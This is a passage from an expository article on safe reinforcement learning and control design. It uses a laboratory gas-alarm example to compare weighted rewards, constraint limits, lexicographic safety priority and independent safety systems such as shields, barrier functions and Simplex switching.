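A multiplier also can't correct for harm that the controller fails to measure. If the controller underestimates harm, the multiplier falls when it should rise. Li and colleagues report that methods that learn from stored data often produce unsafe policies because they underestimate cumulative harm. *Position* adds that a network that keeps within a limit in training can break it on new data, although penalties have the same weakness.

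### An option that no weight selects

No positive weights could select the partial evacuation described earlier, but a limit can select an option of that kind. Suppose the controller's fourth option is now to clear only the floor where the alarm sounded, at a resource cost of 2,500 and with 0.015 expected injuries (invented figures again). This is Pareto-efficient among the four options, since boosting the exhaust is cheaper but less safe and evacuating the building is safer but more expensive. Clearing one floor beats boosting when

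2,500 + 0.015*w* < 320 + 0.02*w*, so *w* > 436,000

and it beats evacuation when

2,500 + 0.015*w* < 4,120 + 0.001*w*, so *w* < about 115,700.

A weighted sum never selects clearing one floor, because the safety weight would have to be both above 436,000 and below 115,700. The option comes closest at a weight of 200,000, where its total is 5,500 and the totals for boosting and evacuating are both 4,320. A safety limit of 0.015 does select it, because carrying on and boosting both exceed the limit, and clearing one floor has a lower total than evacuating once the safety term is removed from the sum.

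A graph with expected harm on the horizontal axis and resource cost on the vertical axis shows why. All points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line with slope −*w*. As this line slides down and to the left, the last option it touches is the one with the lowest total. The line from boosting to evacuating passes through a cost of 1,320 at 0.015 injuries. Clearing one floor has the same expected harm but lies 1,180 above that line, so no weight makes it the option with the lowest total.

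A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives the general result that if the set of achievable results is convex, every Pareto-efficient policy is optimal for some choice of weights. Four separate points don't form a convex set, so this result doesn't apply to them.

A controller that may choose at random can fill the gap. If it evacuates with probability 5/19, or about 26%, and otherwise boosts the exhaust, the expected number of injuries is 0.015 and the expected cost is 1,320. This is as safe on average as clearing one floor and costs 1,180 less. Clearing one floor is therefore no longer Pareto-efficient once random choices are allowed, so a defender of weights can argue that the weighted sum missed no option worth choosing. The constraint has an advantage here only if the designer rejects random choices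 or wants every individual alarm to meet the limit.

The multiplier method also misses the fourth option, clearing one floor. With a limit of 0.015, its weight would stay near 200,000 while the controller switched between boosting and evacuating. At that weight, the Lagrangian equals 4,320 − 200,000 × 0.015 = 1,320, the cost of the random mix. To choose clearing one floor, the controller has to compare each option with the limit directly, which is easy with four options but hard with millions of policies.

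*Position* gives an example with a continuous choice, where the task is to minimise cos *x* for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin *x* at or below a limit such as 0.5. The answer is *x* = π/6, where cos *x* is about 0.87. The weighted form, cos *x* + *c* sin *x*, has its minimum at π/2 for any *c* below 1, which gives twice the permitted value of sin *x*. For any *c* above 1, the minimum is at 0, which meets the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos *x*. Simple multiplier updates also fail to reach π/6 unless they include damping, which makes the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as to the running total of past ones.

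### A monitoring task that no weighted reward can specify

Random choices remove the gap in the laboratory, but a weight can still fail to determine which random choice the controller should make. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a robot that patrols two regions. The robot must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to base. Tossing a fair coin at every step solves the task, because the robot then spends a third of its time in each place.

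A designer could instead give the robot 1 point for each step at the base and a weighted reward for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the robot earns most by returning to base at every opportunity. It then spends half its time there, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward, so incorrect policies are optimal too.

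Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, explains the last case with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy breaks even on average, including always playing rock, but only an equal mix leaves the opponent no way to exploit it. Similarly, under the right multiplier, the right policy ties with others for best.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve the problem by continuing to update the multipliers after training. Each multiplier then tracks how far the robot has fallen short of the time it must spend in a region, and when the shortfall is large enough, the robot goes there. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the robot meets every requirement in the long run with probability 1 and comes close to the best possible result on its main objective. At any given moment, though, the robot is following a policy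 that would break a requirement if it never switched to another.

Memory also strengthens the case for a single reward. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) adds the harm so far to the state and penalises every run that exceeds the limit. With suitable penalties, this reproduces several kinds of limit, including limits on value-at-risk and conditional value-at-risk. Weighted rewards therefore fail because they apply fixed weights to the original state, and a single reward that also takes account of the harm so far can avoid some of these failures.

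### Limits on averages permit rare disasters

A constrained Markov decision process usually limits an average, such as the expected number of injuries. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls such limits soft, because a policy may reach very harmful states as long as it does so rarely. A 10% chance of one injury and a 0.1% chance of a hundred injuries both exactly meet a limit of 0.10 expected injuries.

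*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares two policies for a simple system in which one action brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage. If damage is capped at five units in every run, the best policy takes the action five times and stops. If damage is limited to an average of five units across runs, the best policy continues with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn the same average reward, but a 5/6 chance of continuing means that the second policy does at least ten units of damage in about 16% of runs.

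Designers can choose stricter limits. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes one under which total harm must stay within a threshold with probability 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another, under which the system must stay in a set of safe states for the whole period with at least a stated probability. The length of the period matters because the risk accumulates. If boosting the exhaust leaves a 1% chance of gas in an occupied room at each alarm, there is a 63% chance of this happening at least once in 100 independent alarms. To keep that chance to 2%, the controller would need to cut the risk at each alarm to about 0.02%.

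A limit on the probability of harm does not account for how many people are hurt. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* lets the designer instead limit the average of a curved function of total harm, such as the square of the number of injuries. That average is 0.1 for a 10% chance of one injury and 10 for a 0.1% chance of a hundred, so a limit of 1 would permit the first risk and rule out the second. This makes the controller more complicated, and it may need to track the harm so far to act optimally.

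### Random choices and who bears the risk

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that never randomises and is best from every starting state. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, note that in a constrained process the optimal policy may need to randomise and may depend on the starting state. They trace this to violations of the independence and continuity axioms from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

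A safety limit can violate independence, as the laboratory example shows. Suppose the limit is 0.05 expected injuries per day and an alarm is certain to sound today. Carrying on would cause 0.1 expected injuries, which breaks the limit, so the controller prefers to boost the exhaust. If the chance of an alarm is only one in ten, a plan to carry on causes 0.01 expected injuries, and the controller prefers it because it is within the limit and uses less energy. Adding the same 90% chance of a day without an alarm to both options has reversed the controller's preference. A defender of the limit can reply that it was meant to control total exposure, which is lower when alarms are rare.

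The amount of randomness can be small. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) proves that a problem with *M* constraints has an optimal policy that needs at most *M* more actions than one without randomness. When the number of states is finite, a single limit on harm therefore requires a random choice between two actions in at most one state.

Even one such choice may be hard to defend. Szepesvári expects questions about accountability if chance decides what an autonomous vehicle does. In the laboratory, somebody injured during a boosted alarm could ask why the controller evacuated the building for an identical alarm the day before. A multiplier method doesn't choose at random, but its choice would be no easier to defend, because it depends on a weight left over from earlier alarms.

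In the laboratory, refusing to randomise leads to a loss of 1,180, the difference between clearing one floor and using the random mix. Szepesvári shows that the loss can be as large as the gap between the best and worst policies. Finding out whether any non-random policy meets the limits is also NP-hard, which means no known method is fast on every large case.

### The limit is a value judgement

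Someone has to choose the limit, and any limit implies a weight. The average limit of 0.05 leads to a multiplier of 3,750 kilowatt-hours per injury, or about $560 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The limit of 0.015 leads to 200,000 kilowatt-hours, or $30,000. A manager who thought 0.05 sounded strict might reconsider on learning that the controller would not use $600 worth of energy to prevent an injury. A designer who sets a limit should therefore check whether anyone would defend the multiplier as a price for preventing an injury, and one who sets a weight should check how much harm it permits.

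One limit can also imply different weights in different places. If every resource cost in a second laboratory were ten times as high, the same limit of 0.015 would imply a weight of 2,000,000 there. Whether that difference is acceptable is a question of fairness, which calculation can't settle. Defenders of a single weight would move some spending to the cheaper building, where it prevents more injuries. Defenders of a common limit can answer that people in the expensive building have the same claim to protection.

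Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, see no meaningful "acceptable" amount of failure where any violation is catastrophic, so they require zero violations. Designers then don't have to choose how many violations to allow, but only a system that has some completely safe policy can comply, and the laboratory has no such policy.

### When no action meets the limit

A limit that works for ordinary alarms can become impossible to meet in an emergency. If a second sensor confirms the leak, its probability rises from 5% to 100%, and the expected injuries from every option rise twentyfold, to 2 for carrying on, 0.4 for boosting, 0.3 for clearing one floor and 0.02 for evacuating. All four exceed the limit of 0.015, so a program that accepts only permitted actions has nothing to choose. According to *Position*, a multiplier that never stops growing during training is often a sign that the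 limit can't be met.

Engineers commonly respond by relaxing the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust MPC* (2019) does this for predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly plans a short way ahead. The controller may exceed a limit on the system's state but pays a charge in proportion to the excess. Limits on its own actions, such as a maximum fan speed, don't need relaxing because the controller can always obey them. For the laboratory, the relaxed problem is to minimise

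resource cost + *r* × (expected injuries above 0.015)

where *r* is the charge per injury. At an ordinary 5% alarm, any *r* above 436,000 makes the controller clear one floor, just as the strict limit does. A charge on the excess can select this option although a weight on all harm can't, because the charge stops at the limit and the controller gets no further credit for evacuating. Engineers call a charge that is large enough to reproduce the strict limit an exact penalty.

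A designer who sets a lower charge is again trading safety against resources. At *r* = 100,000, the controller boosts the exhaust at a 5% alarm, because the charge for exceeding the limit by 0.005 is only 500. At *r* = 5,000, it boosts the exhaust even when the leak is certain, because the total is 2,245, compared with 4,145 for evacuating. If a fire breaks out and stronger fans would feed it, the controller may have to exceed either a limit on gas or a limit on smoke, and the ratio between the two charges determines which.

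A recovery mode avoids these charges by ignoring resources until the system is back within its limit. In the confirmed leak, it evacuates because that action has the least expected harm. Constrained Policy Optimization, a method for training controllers, includes a similar step. When no nearby policy meets the limit, it changes the current policy in the direction that reduces harm fastest.

Wagner and colleagues show that reducing harm as fast as possible during recovery can teach a controller to avoid states it should visit. In their example, one state offers both a harmful action and a harmless one, and the best policy visits that state and takes the harmless action. A controller in recovery can't learn to visit it more often, because each update can change the policy only so much, and making the visit more likely would leave less of that change for reducing harm. They instead require each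 update to achieve only a fraction of the greatest possible reduction in harm, which leaves room to improve performance. They prove that in finite systems an idealised version of this method still reaches the lowest achievable harm, so the fraction affects the course of training but not the safety of the final policy.

In a working building, no such proof guarantees that a recovery mode will keep disruption and energy use reasonable. The controller would clear the whole campus even if that only cut expected injuries from 0.02 to 0.0199. To prevent that, a designer has to set a safety weight that specifies how much disruption is acceptable to avoid a ten-thousandth of an expected injury.

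## The case for strict priority to safety

A recovery mode that would clear a whole campus for a tiny gain in safety is already applying strict priority, because it compares options on safety first and on resources only to break ties. Some designers want this rule in force all the time. They believe that electricity and staff time can't compensate anyone for an injury, so no saving justifies extra risk. The rule is also called lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

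With strict priority, the designer doesn't have to put a weight on an injury or choose a limit on harm. The controller also always has a permitted action, because some option always has the lowest expected harm. This was not true of the limit of 0.015 expected injuries in the confirmed leak.

### Hausner's theorem

Strict priority keeps three of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and gives up continuity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern briefly considered such rankings in 1947, as *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025) recounts, and Melvin Hausner worked out the consequences in 1954. By his theorem, any ranking of lotteries that satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence can be represented by giving each outcome a list of utilities. Each lottery then has a list of expected utilities, and the better of two lotteries is the one with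 the higher value in the first entry where their lists differ. With finitely many outcomes the list is finite, and if the ranking also satisfies continuity, one entry is enough. Peter Fishburn published a simpler derivation in *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971).

In the laboratory, the list has two entries, expected injuries and resource cost, both negated. Evacuating has (−0.001, −4,120), boosting the exhaust has (−0.02, −320) and carrying on has (−0.10, −20). Evacuating has the highest first entry, so the controller chooses it regardless of its resource cost. A designer could add any multiple of the first entry to the second without changing any choice, because the second counts only when the first entries are equal. Adding even a tiny multiple of the second entry to the first would bring back a safety weight.

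For these three options, an ordinary weight above 200,000 gives the same result as strict priority. But no single utility function can reproduce strict priority over a continuous range of harms and costs. Suppose one could. At each level of harm, a cost of 0 would have to score higher than a cost of 1, leaving a gap between the two scores. Gaps for different levels of harm can't overlap, and each gap contains at least one fraction. But a continuous scale has more levels of harm than there are fractions, so the function can't exist.

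### The Safety First axiom

Hausner's theorem does not determine how many entries the list needs. Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two are enough. They single out one outcome as critically unsafe. Under their Safety First axiom, a lottery with any chance of that outcome is worse than every lottery over safe outcomes.

Strict priority to safety violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. An ordinary evening and a needless evacuation are both safe, but the ordinary evening is better. Continuity requires that some gamble between the ordinary evening and an unsafe outcome be exactly as good as the evacuation. No probability satisfies this, because any chance of the unsafe outcome makes the gamble worse than the evacuation, and removing that chance leaves just the ordinary evening, which is better.

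Shakerinava and colleagues keep continuity among the safe outcomes and prove that the preferences then fit a two-part utility. Every safe outcome gets (0, *u*), where *u* is an ordinary utility, and the unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0). The expected value of the first part is the probability of safety minus one. If two options are equally safe, the one with the higher expected utility given safety is preferred.

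Because there is only one unsafe outcome, the first entry measures the probability of an accident but not its severity. If any injury counts as unsafe, a controller built this way would choose a 0.1% chance of a hundred injuries over a 0.2% chance of one. A designer can avoid this by putting expected injuries in the first entry, as in the laboratory example. Hausner's theorem allows this, although the Safety First axiom no longer describes the result.

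For repeated decisions, the researchers assume that past events don't change preferences about what comes next. Unlike the collision penalty in the simulated truck, the safety entry is then not discounted over time, so an accident a hundred steps away lowers it as much as an accident now.

They also prove that a lexicographic decision process with finitely many states and actions has a fixed, non-random policy that is optimal from every starting state, a guarantee that constrained problems lack. Under strict priority, two identical alarms would therefore get the same response. The proof assumes that every entry is discounted, but the safety entry is not. For a finite system with discounted resource costs, the result still holds, by a two-step argument that is not in the paper. The first step is to keep, in each state, only the actions that minimise the chance of ever reaching the unsafe outcome.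 The second is to solve the remaining problem, which is an ordinary discounted one and so has a fixed optimal policy.

Shakerinava and colleagues restrict lexicographic objectives to cases where goals can't be traded off, and concede that such cases may be less common in practice. They add that these problems remain hard to solve, and that a simpler single reward may be enough when the designer knows the environment and it doesn't change.

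### Layered utilities

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, arrive at ranked utilities from a different problem, in which an AI assistant should shut down when its user tells it to, neither block nor provoke the command, and otherwise do its work well. If the user's preferences about shutdown don't depend on the task, and their preferences about the task don't depend on shutdown, the utility is the sum of a term for obeying and a term for the work.

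The bonus for obeying has to exceed anything the assistant could gain by disobeying. Suppose, for illustration, that a task is worth up to 10. A bonus of 11 is enough for one task, but three tasks need a bonus of more than 30, and no finite bonus is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. An infinite bonus also fails, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 8, so good work and bad work would have the same utility. Benavoli and colleagues therefore put obedience in a first layer and the work in a second. They call such utilities non-Archimedean, which here means that no number of completed tasks can equal the value of one act of obedience.

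This is a problem for the large-penalty reply, which relies on discounting to keep the total of all future savings finite. If future savings aren't discounted and the controller runs indefinitely, no finite penalty is large enough to outweigh them. A designer who accepts discounting doesn't face this problem.

The same paper argues against completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. A person forced to choose between two options she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a system that learns from her choices will treat the reversal as a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove that leaving the decision to her is then never the best choice for a system with no uncertainty about her utility. They propose letting people answer that two options are incomparable.

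If the laboratory's manager gave that answer about evacuating and boosting, the controller would still have to do something. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* lists options including doing nothing, asking a person, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and finds none of them ideal. During a gas alarm, doing nothing means carrying on, and a person may take minutes to reply. Strict priority avoids this problem because it ranks every pair of options. But priority can also be combined with leaving some pairs unranked. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2017) prove in *Representation of strongly independent preorders by vector-valued functions* that lists of utilities can still represent a ranking that lacks both completeness and continuity.

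### Ranked objectives in working systems

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, train controllers to follow ranked objectives. In one family of methods, the controller estimates each action's long-run value separately for each objective. It keeps the actions whose safety value is within a small tolerance of the best, then chooses among them by their value on the next objective. Another family improves safety first, records the level reached, then improves the next objective without letting safety fall below that level. These methods use Lagrange multipliers, as constrained methods do, but the limit is learned during training, so the designer doesn't need to know beforehand how safe the system can become.

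The tolerance is necessary because estimates from data almost never tie exactly, and without ties the lower objectives would have no effect. Skalse and colleagues prove that the first family reaches the lexicographic optimum if the tolerance is smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions. Designers generally can't know that gap in advance. For any other tolerance, the guaranteed loss on the top objective is at most

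tolerance ÷ (1 − discount factor)

With a tolerance of 0.001 expected injuries and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 0.1 injuries, the same number that continuing through a 5% alarm would cause.

These guarantees apply to the finished policy, and the controller may behave unsafely while it learns. Ranking also sets no minimum level of safety. In a simulated junction with dense traffic, every method in the comparison collided about as often as a car acting at random, and the lexicographic learners then got better at reaching their destination. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, but an engineer responsible for safety would want the car to stop. Later researchers have applied ranked objectives to urban driving, and *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines the ranking with thresholds.

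Engineers can also write the ranking by hand. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how nuTonomy did this for its self-driving cars. Each rule assigns every outcome a number for how badly the outcome violates a requirement, and a rulebook ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. When the rulebook ranks every rule above or below every other, the outcomes are ranked in strict lexicographic order. Otherwise some outcomes stay incomparable until engineers add more rankings.

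The engineers define violations by degree, so a car that must break a rule breaks it as little as possible. They measure a violation of a 45 km/h speed limit by the time spent above it, and a violation of the rule against harming people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies. The system has no forbidden plans, so if every outcome is terrible, the car takes the least terrible one.

One of their tests shows how much the outcome depends on which rule ranks highest. Two vehicles appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 metres per second, too close for it to stop. With a single collision rule, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more room to brake, and hit a vehicle there. The engineers then ranked collisions for which the car would be at fault above collisions caused by others. This time the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong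 way, at a higher speed than in the first test. Strict priority protected the company from liability but made the impact harder, and no difference in speed could have outweighed the ranking.

In 2019 nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen ranked groups. Engineers may still combine rules within a group using weights. Censi and colleagues argue that governments should settle the rankings for safety and liability after public debate, because engineers shouldn't make those choices alone.

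### A one-in-a-million alarm

A controller that gives safety strict priority evacuates the laboratory when an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, and still does so when the chance is one in a million. In the second case, the expected injuries are 0.000002 for carrying on, 0.0000004 for boosting and 0.00000002 for evacuating, and the controller picks the lowest, however small the difference. Evacuating uses 3,800 kilowatt-hours more than boosting and prevents 0.00000038 more injuries, or 10 billion kilowatt-hours per injury prevented. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $1.5 billion, more than a hundred times the official American figure for preventing a death.

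The controller would also keep the building empty on days without an alarm, because a leak is still possible when the sensor is silent. Energy and disruption would hardly ever affect a decision, since two estimates of risk are almost never identical. If two fan settings differed in the seventh decimal place of expected injuries, the controller would pick the apparently safer one however much energy it used or disruption it caused, although the difference might be only estimation error.

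### Thresholds and slack

The usual fix is to treat small risks, or small differences in risk, as equal. With a threshold, any harm below a stated level counts as zero. Censi and colleagues apply a threshold to distance. A car violates their clearance rule only when it passes an obstacle more closely than a set minimum, and extra distance beyond that makes no difference under the rule.

Suppose the laboratory's threshold is 0.0001 expected injuries per alarm. The controller carries on when the chance of a real leak is at most 1 in 20,000, boosts the exhaust up to 1 in 4,000 and evacuates above that. This is sensible, but the threshold reintroduces the trade-off. At 1 in 4,000, the controller boosts the exhaust rather than give up 3,800 to prevent another 0.000095 expected injuries, which implies a weight of 40 million, or $6 million per injury. At 1 in 20,000, the step from carrying on to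 boosting implies a weight of only 3.75 million. The designer has in effect set a constraint and added a rule to choose the safest option when no option meets it.

Slack works on differences instead. An option that is within a stated distance of a safer one counts as equally safe, and the cheaper of the two wins. At the 5% alarm, a slack of 0.09 expected injuries produces a cycle:

- Carrying on and boosting differ by 0.08, so they tie on safety and carrying on wins on cost.
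- Boosting and evacuating differ by 0.019, so they tie and boosting wins on cost.
- Carrying on and evacuating differ by 0.099, so evacuating wins on safety.

The comparisons are intransitive, so the result depends on their order. A program that first compares carrying on with boosting, and then the winner with evacuating, will evacuate. If it compares boosting with evacuating first, it will carry on.

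Skalse and colleagues' selection rule avoids the cycle by measuring the tolerance from the safest option available. With the same tolerance of 0.09, it rules out carrying on, which is 0.099 worse than evacuating, and then chooses boosting over evacuating because boosting does better on energy and disruption overall. But if the exits jam and evacuation becomes impossible, boosting becomes the safest option. Carrying on is only 0.08 worse than boosting, so the controller switches from boosting the fans to carrying on, even though it has only lost an option it wasn't going to use.

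A fixed threshold causes neither problem, because each option's score doesn't depend on the alternatives. Censi and colleagues prove that a rulebook's ranking is transitive whatever violation measures it uses. Skalse and colleagues suggest rounding the estimates as one form of tolerance, which also scores each option independently. But small differences near a cutoff can then change the decision. If the controller rounds to the nearest hundredth, estimates of 0.0149 and 0.0151 become 0.01 and 0.02, so a difference of 0.0002 can make it evacuate the building.

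### The objection from vanishing probabilities

Philosophers who accept continuity think the one-in-a-million alarm illustrates a general problem with strict priority. Almost every useful action carries some probability of killing somebody, so a rule that gives life strict priority over everything else requires inaction whenever inaction is even slightly safer, however small the risk. Benavoli and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, noting that a robot that applied "do not kill" literally might refuse to drive out for coffee.

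One reply to the evidence for continuity is that people who cross a street for £10 accept a risk to themselves, which doesn't show that a company may impose a similar risk on its staff to save electricity. This reply has some merit, but it doesn't justify strict priority, because the same staff would probably object to a controller that sent them home every day over a leak that almost certainly didn't exist.

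A defender can also point out that evacuation carries risks, since people fall on stairs. If each evacuation causes 0.00001 expected injuries (an invented figure), strict priority clears the building only when the chance of a real leak is above about 1 in 38,000. At one in a million, it boosts the exhaust instead. That removes the most absurd result, but the controller's behaviour now depends on an injury rate that few buildings could estimate accurately. The controller would also boost the exhaust for any chance of a leak, however small, because any reduction in risk still outranks any energy saving.

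Others would ignore probabilities below some level, which is a philosophical version of the threshold. But small risks add up, so a controller that disregards 0.0001 expected injuries at each of 10,000 alarms may disregard one whole injury. A designer could apply the threshold to a year's total risk, but would then have to decide how much risk to allow per year, as with any constraint.

Benavoli and colleagues give the most workable answer, which is to reserve the top layer for clear requirements that the system can reliably meet. A shutdown command qualifies if something else makes the surroundings safe, as a qualified pilot does when an autopilot switches off. They consider vaguer requirements with uncertain outcomes much harder to handle this way, but still possible if similar arrangements exist. For the laboratory, "never turn off the gas sensor to save power" is a good candidate for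 strict priority, because the controller can always obey it and loses little by doing so. The designer still needs another way to decide when an alarm justifies an evacuation.

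## The case for a separate safety system that can overrule the optimiser

Chemical plants normally leave such decisions to a separate safety system, with its own sensors, wiring and computer, that can overrule the controller running the process. In the laboratory, this would mean a second set of gas sensors wired directly to the exhaust fans and the evacuation alarm. If the gas exceeded a fixed concentration, the fans would go to full speed and the alarm would sound, whatever the optimiser had chosen. The optimiser would still weigh energy against disruption the rest of the time.

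Engineers who favour a separate safety system worry about wrong estimates as well as wrong weights. If a blocked gas sensor reads clean air, the optimiser estimates that carrying on will cause zero injuries. It then carries on whether it uses a safety weight of a million, a limit of 0.015 expected injuries or strict priority for safety, because all three rely on that estimate.

### Why plants keep protection apart from control

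*Functional safety*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes process control systems as normally designed "to maximise production rather than to prevent accidents", although their failures can cause accidents. HSE's *Control systems* therefore limits how far a plant may rely on them. Unless a control system has been built to safety standards, operators can claim a failure rate no better than one per 100,000 hours, or about one every eleven years.

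Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set out how to build the safety system. IEC 61508 is the general standard, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Their governing principle is that the safety system must be independent of the process controller, so that it keeps working when the controller is faulty, has failed or is being worked on.

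A calculation with invented figures shows why the safety system's independence matters. Suppose the ordinary controller fails once in eleven years, and each failure releases gas unless the safety system stops it. If the safety system fails one time in a hundred, independently of the controller, gas escapes about once in 1,100 years. But if 5% of the controller's failures also disable the safety system, because the two share a sensor or a power supply, gas escapes about once in 185 years.

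IEC's (2003) guidance on IEC 61511 describes a tank whose controller and safety system share one level sensor. If the sensor fails and reads low, the controller opens the valve to refill the tank. The safety system gets the same low reading, so it doesn't stop the tank from overfilling. Even two sensors can fail together if they use the same kind of connection to the tank and both connections clog. When the two systems share a valve, IEC recommends that the safety system cut the power at the valve, so that its command overrides the controller's.

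Separation also lets engineers retune the controller without having to prove the safety system again, and a small safety system is easier to check. In the requirements of the same standard, IEC (2003) excluded artificial intelligence from general-purpose safety computers that a plant selects on their past record for functions at the second of four integrity levels. A 2016 edition, published in Britain as BSI's *Functional safety* (2017), has replaced that text. The standard still includes separation, but it need not be total. The 61508 Association (2023), an industry body, describes arrangements ranging from complete physical separation, which it calls a legacy concept, to integrated systems.

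HSE distinguishes two kinds of protection. A trip acts when a measurement passes a safe limit, for example by shutting off a flow. An interlock blocks a command that would start a hazard. Researchers have developed more elaborate versions of both for controllers that learn or optimise.

### Shields

A shield is a program that blocks every action that might leave the system unable to avoid an unsafe state. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build one for a controller that learns by trial and error in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). They illustrate it with a hot water tank, where the heater's energy use depends on the water level in an unknown way. The controller learns which levels save energy, while the shield keeps the tank from overflowing or running dry.

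The designer first writes down the safety rules and a rough model of how the surroundings can behave. In one example, a tank holds 100 litres. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second. To limit wear, the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds.

A program then treats the problem as a game in which the surroundings always make the worst move the model allows. It discards every state from which the surroundings could force a violation, then every state from which they could force the system into a discarded state, and repeats the second step until there are no more states to discard. The remaining states form the winning region. In each of these states, the shield permits exactly the actions certain to keep the system inside the region. Meyer and colleagues, who used the same kind of game for a heating and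 ventilation controller, note that it has a unique largest set of permitted actions, so the designer doesn't have to choose between shields.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could bring the level to 100, so a trip that acted only when the tank was almost full would be too late. Likewise, if the valve closed at 3 litres, three seconds of outflow could empty the tank, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4.

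The shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions, or let it choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. With replacement, the designer must decide what feedback the learner gets for the unsafe choice. If the learner credits that choice with the reward for the safe replacement, it may keep choosing the unsafe action forever. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield stays in place after training.

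### Control barrier functions

Fans and steering wheels have continuous settings, so a list of permitted actions is less practical for them. Engineers can instead define a barrier function *h*, a number that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, use the standard condition on the control input *u*, which for a simple linear case reads

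rate of change of *h* under *u* ≥ −*a* × *h*

where *a* is a positive number chosen by the designer. At the boundary *h* is zero, so the condition forbids any further fall. Away from the boundary *h* may shrink, but more slowly the closer it gets to zero.

When the optimiser proposes a control *u*₀ that breaks the condition, a small optimisation finds the nearest control that satisfies it. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, write this problem in an equivalent form:

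minimise the distance between *u* and *u*₀, subject to the barrier condition

Energy and disruption don't appear in this problem. They matter only through *u*₀, which the filter changes as little as it can.

In the laboratory (again with invented figures), let *c* be the gas concentration in parts per million (ppm) and 50 the limit, so *h* = 50 − *c*. The worst leak in the model adds 10 ppm per minute, and fans at speed *u*, between 0 and 1, remove 0.5*uc* per minute. The condition becomes

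0.5*uc* ≥ 10 − *a*(50 − *c*)

The table gives the lowest fan speed that the filter accepts.

| Setting *a* | At 20 ppm | At 30 ppm | At 40 ppm | At 50 ppm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 25% | 33% | 38% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |

If *a* is 0.5 and the optimiser sets the fan speed to 10% at 40 ppm to save electricity, the filter raises it to 25%. If the optimiser sets it to 60%, the filter doesn't change it. All three settings keep the gas within the limit as long as the model is right, but a lower *a* makes the fans start earlier and use more energy. Wei and Liu found a similar difference between barrier functions, which intervene often but gently, and a method that waits until the system reaches the boundary, which intervenes less often but more sharply. Combining the two gave the best results in the vast majority of their simulated tests.

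Their analysis assumes that the controller can apply an input of any size. Real fans have a top speed, so the designer also has to check that some available speed always satisfies the condition, as full speed does in this example.

### The Simplex arrangement

A third approach hands control to a different controller when the system gets close to danger. In the Simplex architecture, developed by Lui Sha and colleagues, an unverified advanced controller runs the system most of the time, while a simple baseline controller that engineers have proved safe stands by. A verified switch hands control to the baseline controller before the system can leave the recoverable states, which are those from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on.

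Mehmood and colleagues calculate the switching point from the worst that could happen before the next check. In the laboratory example, the baseline controller runs the fans at full speed and the switch checks the air once a minute. With the fans off, the gas could rise by 10 ppm between checks, so the baseline controller takes over above 40 ppm. To avoid constant switching, the switch returns control to the optimiser only when the system has a margin of several steps. With a margin of two steps, that happens below 30 ppm.

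The baseline controller ignores energy, but it may still have several hazards to balance. Mehmood and colleagues use a weighted sum in which each hazard gets more weight as it gets closer. They note that the action with the best total can still make one hazard worse, so they allow only actions that satisfy every barrier condition. They prove that a group of robots stays safe if each one runs its own copy of the arrangement, and they test it on simulated flocks, ground vehicles and a small electricity grid.

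### EnergyShield

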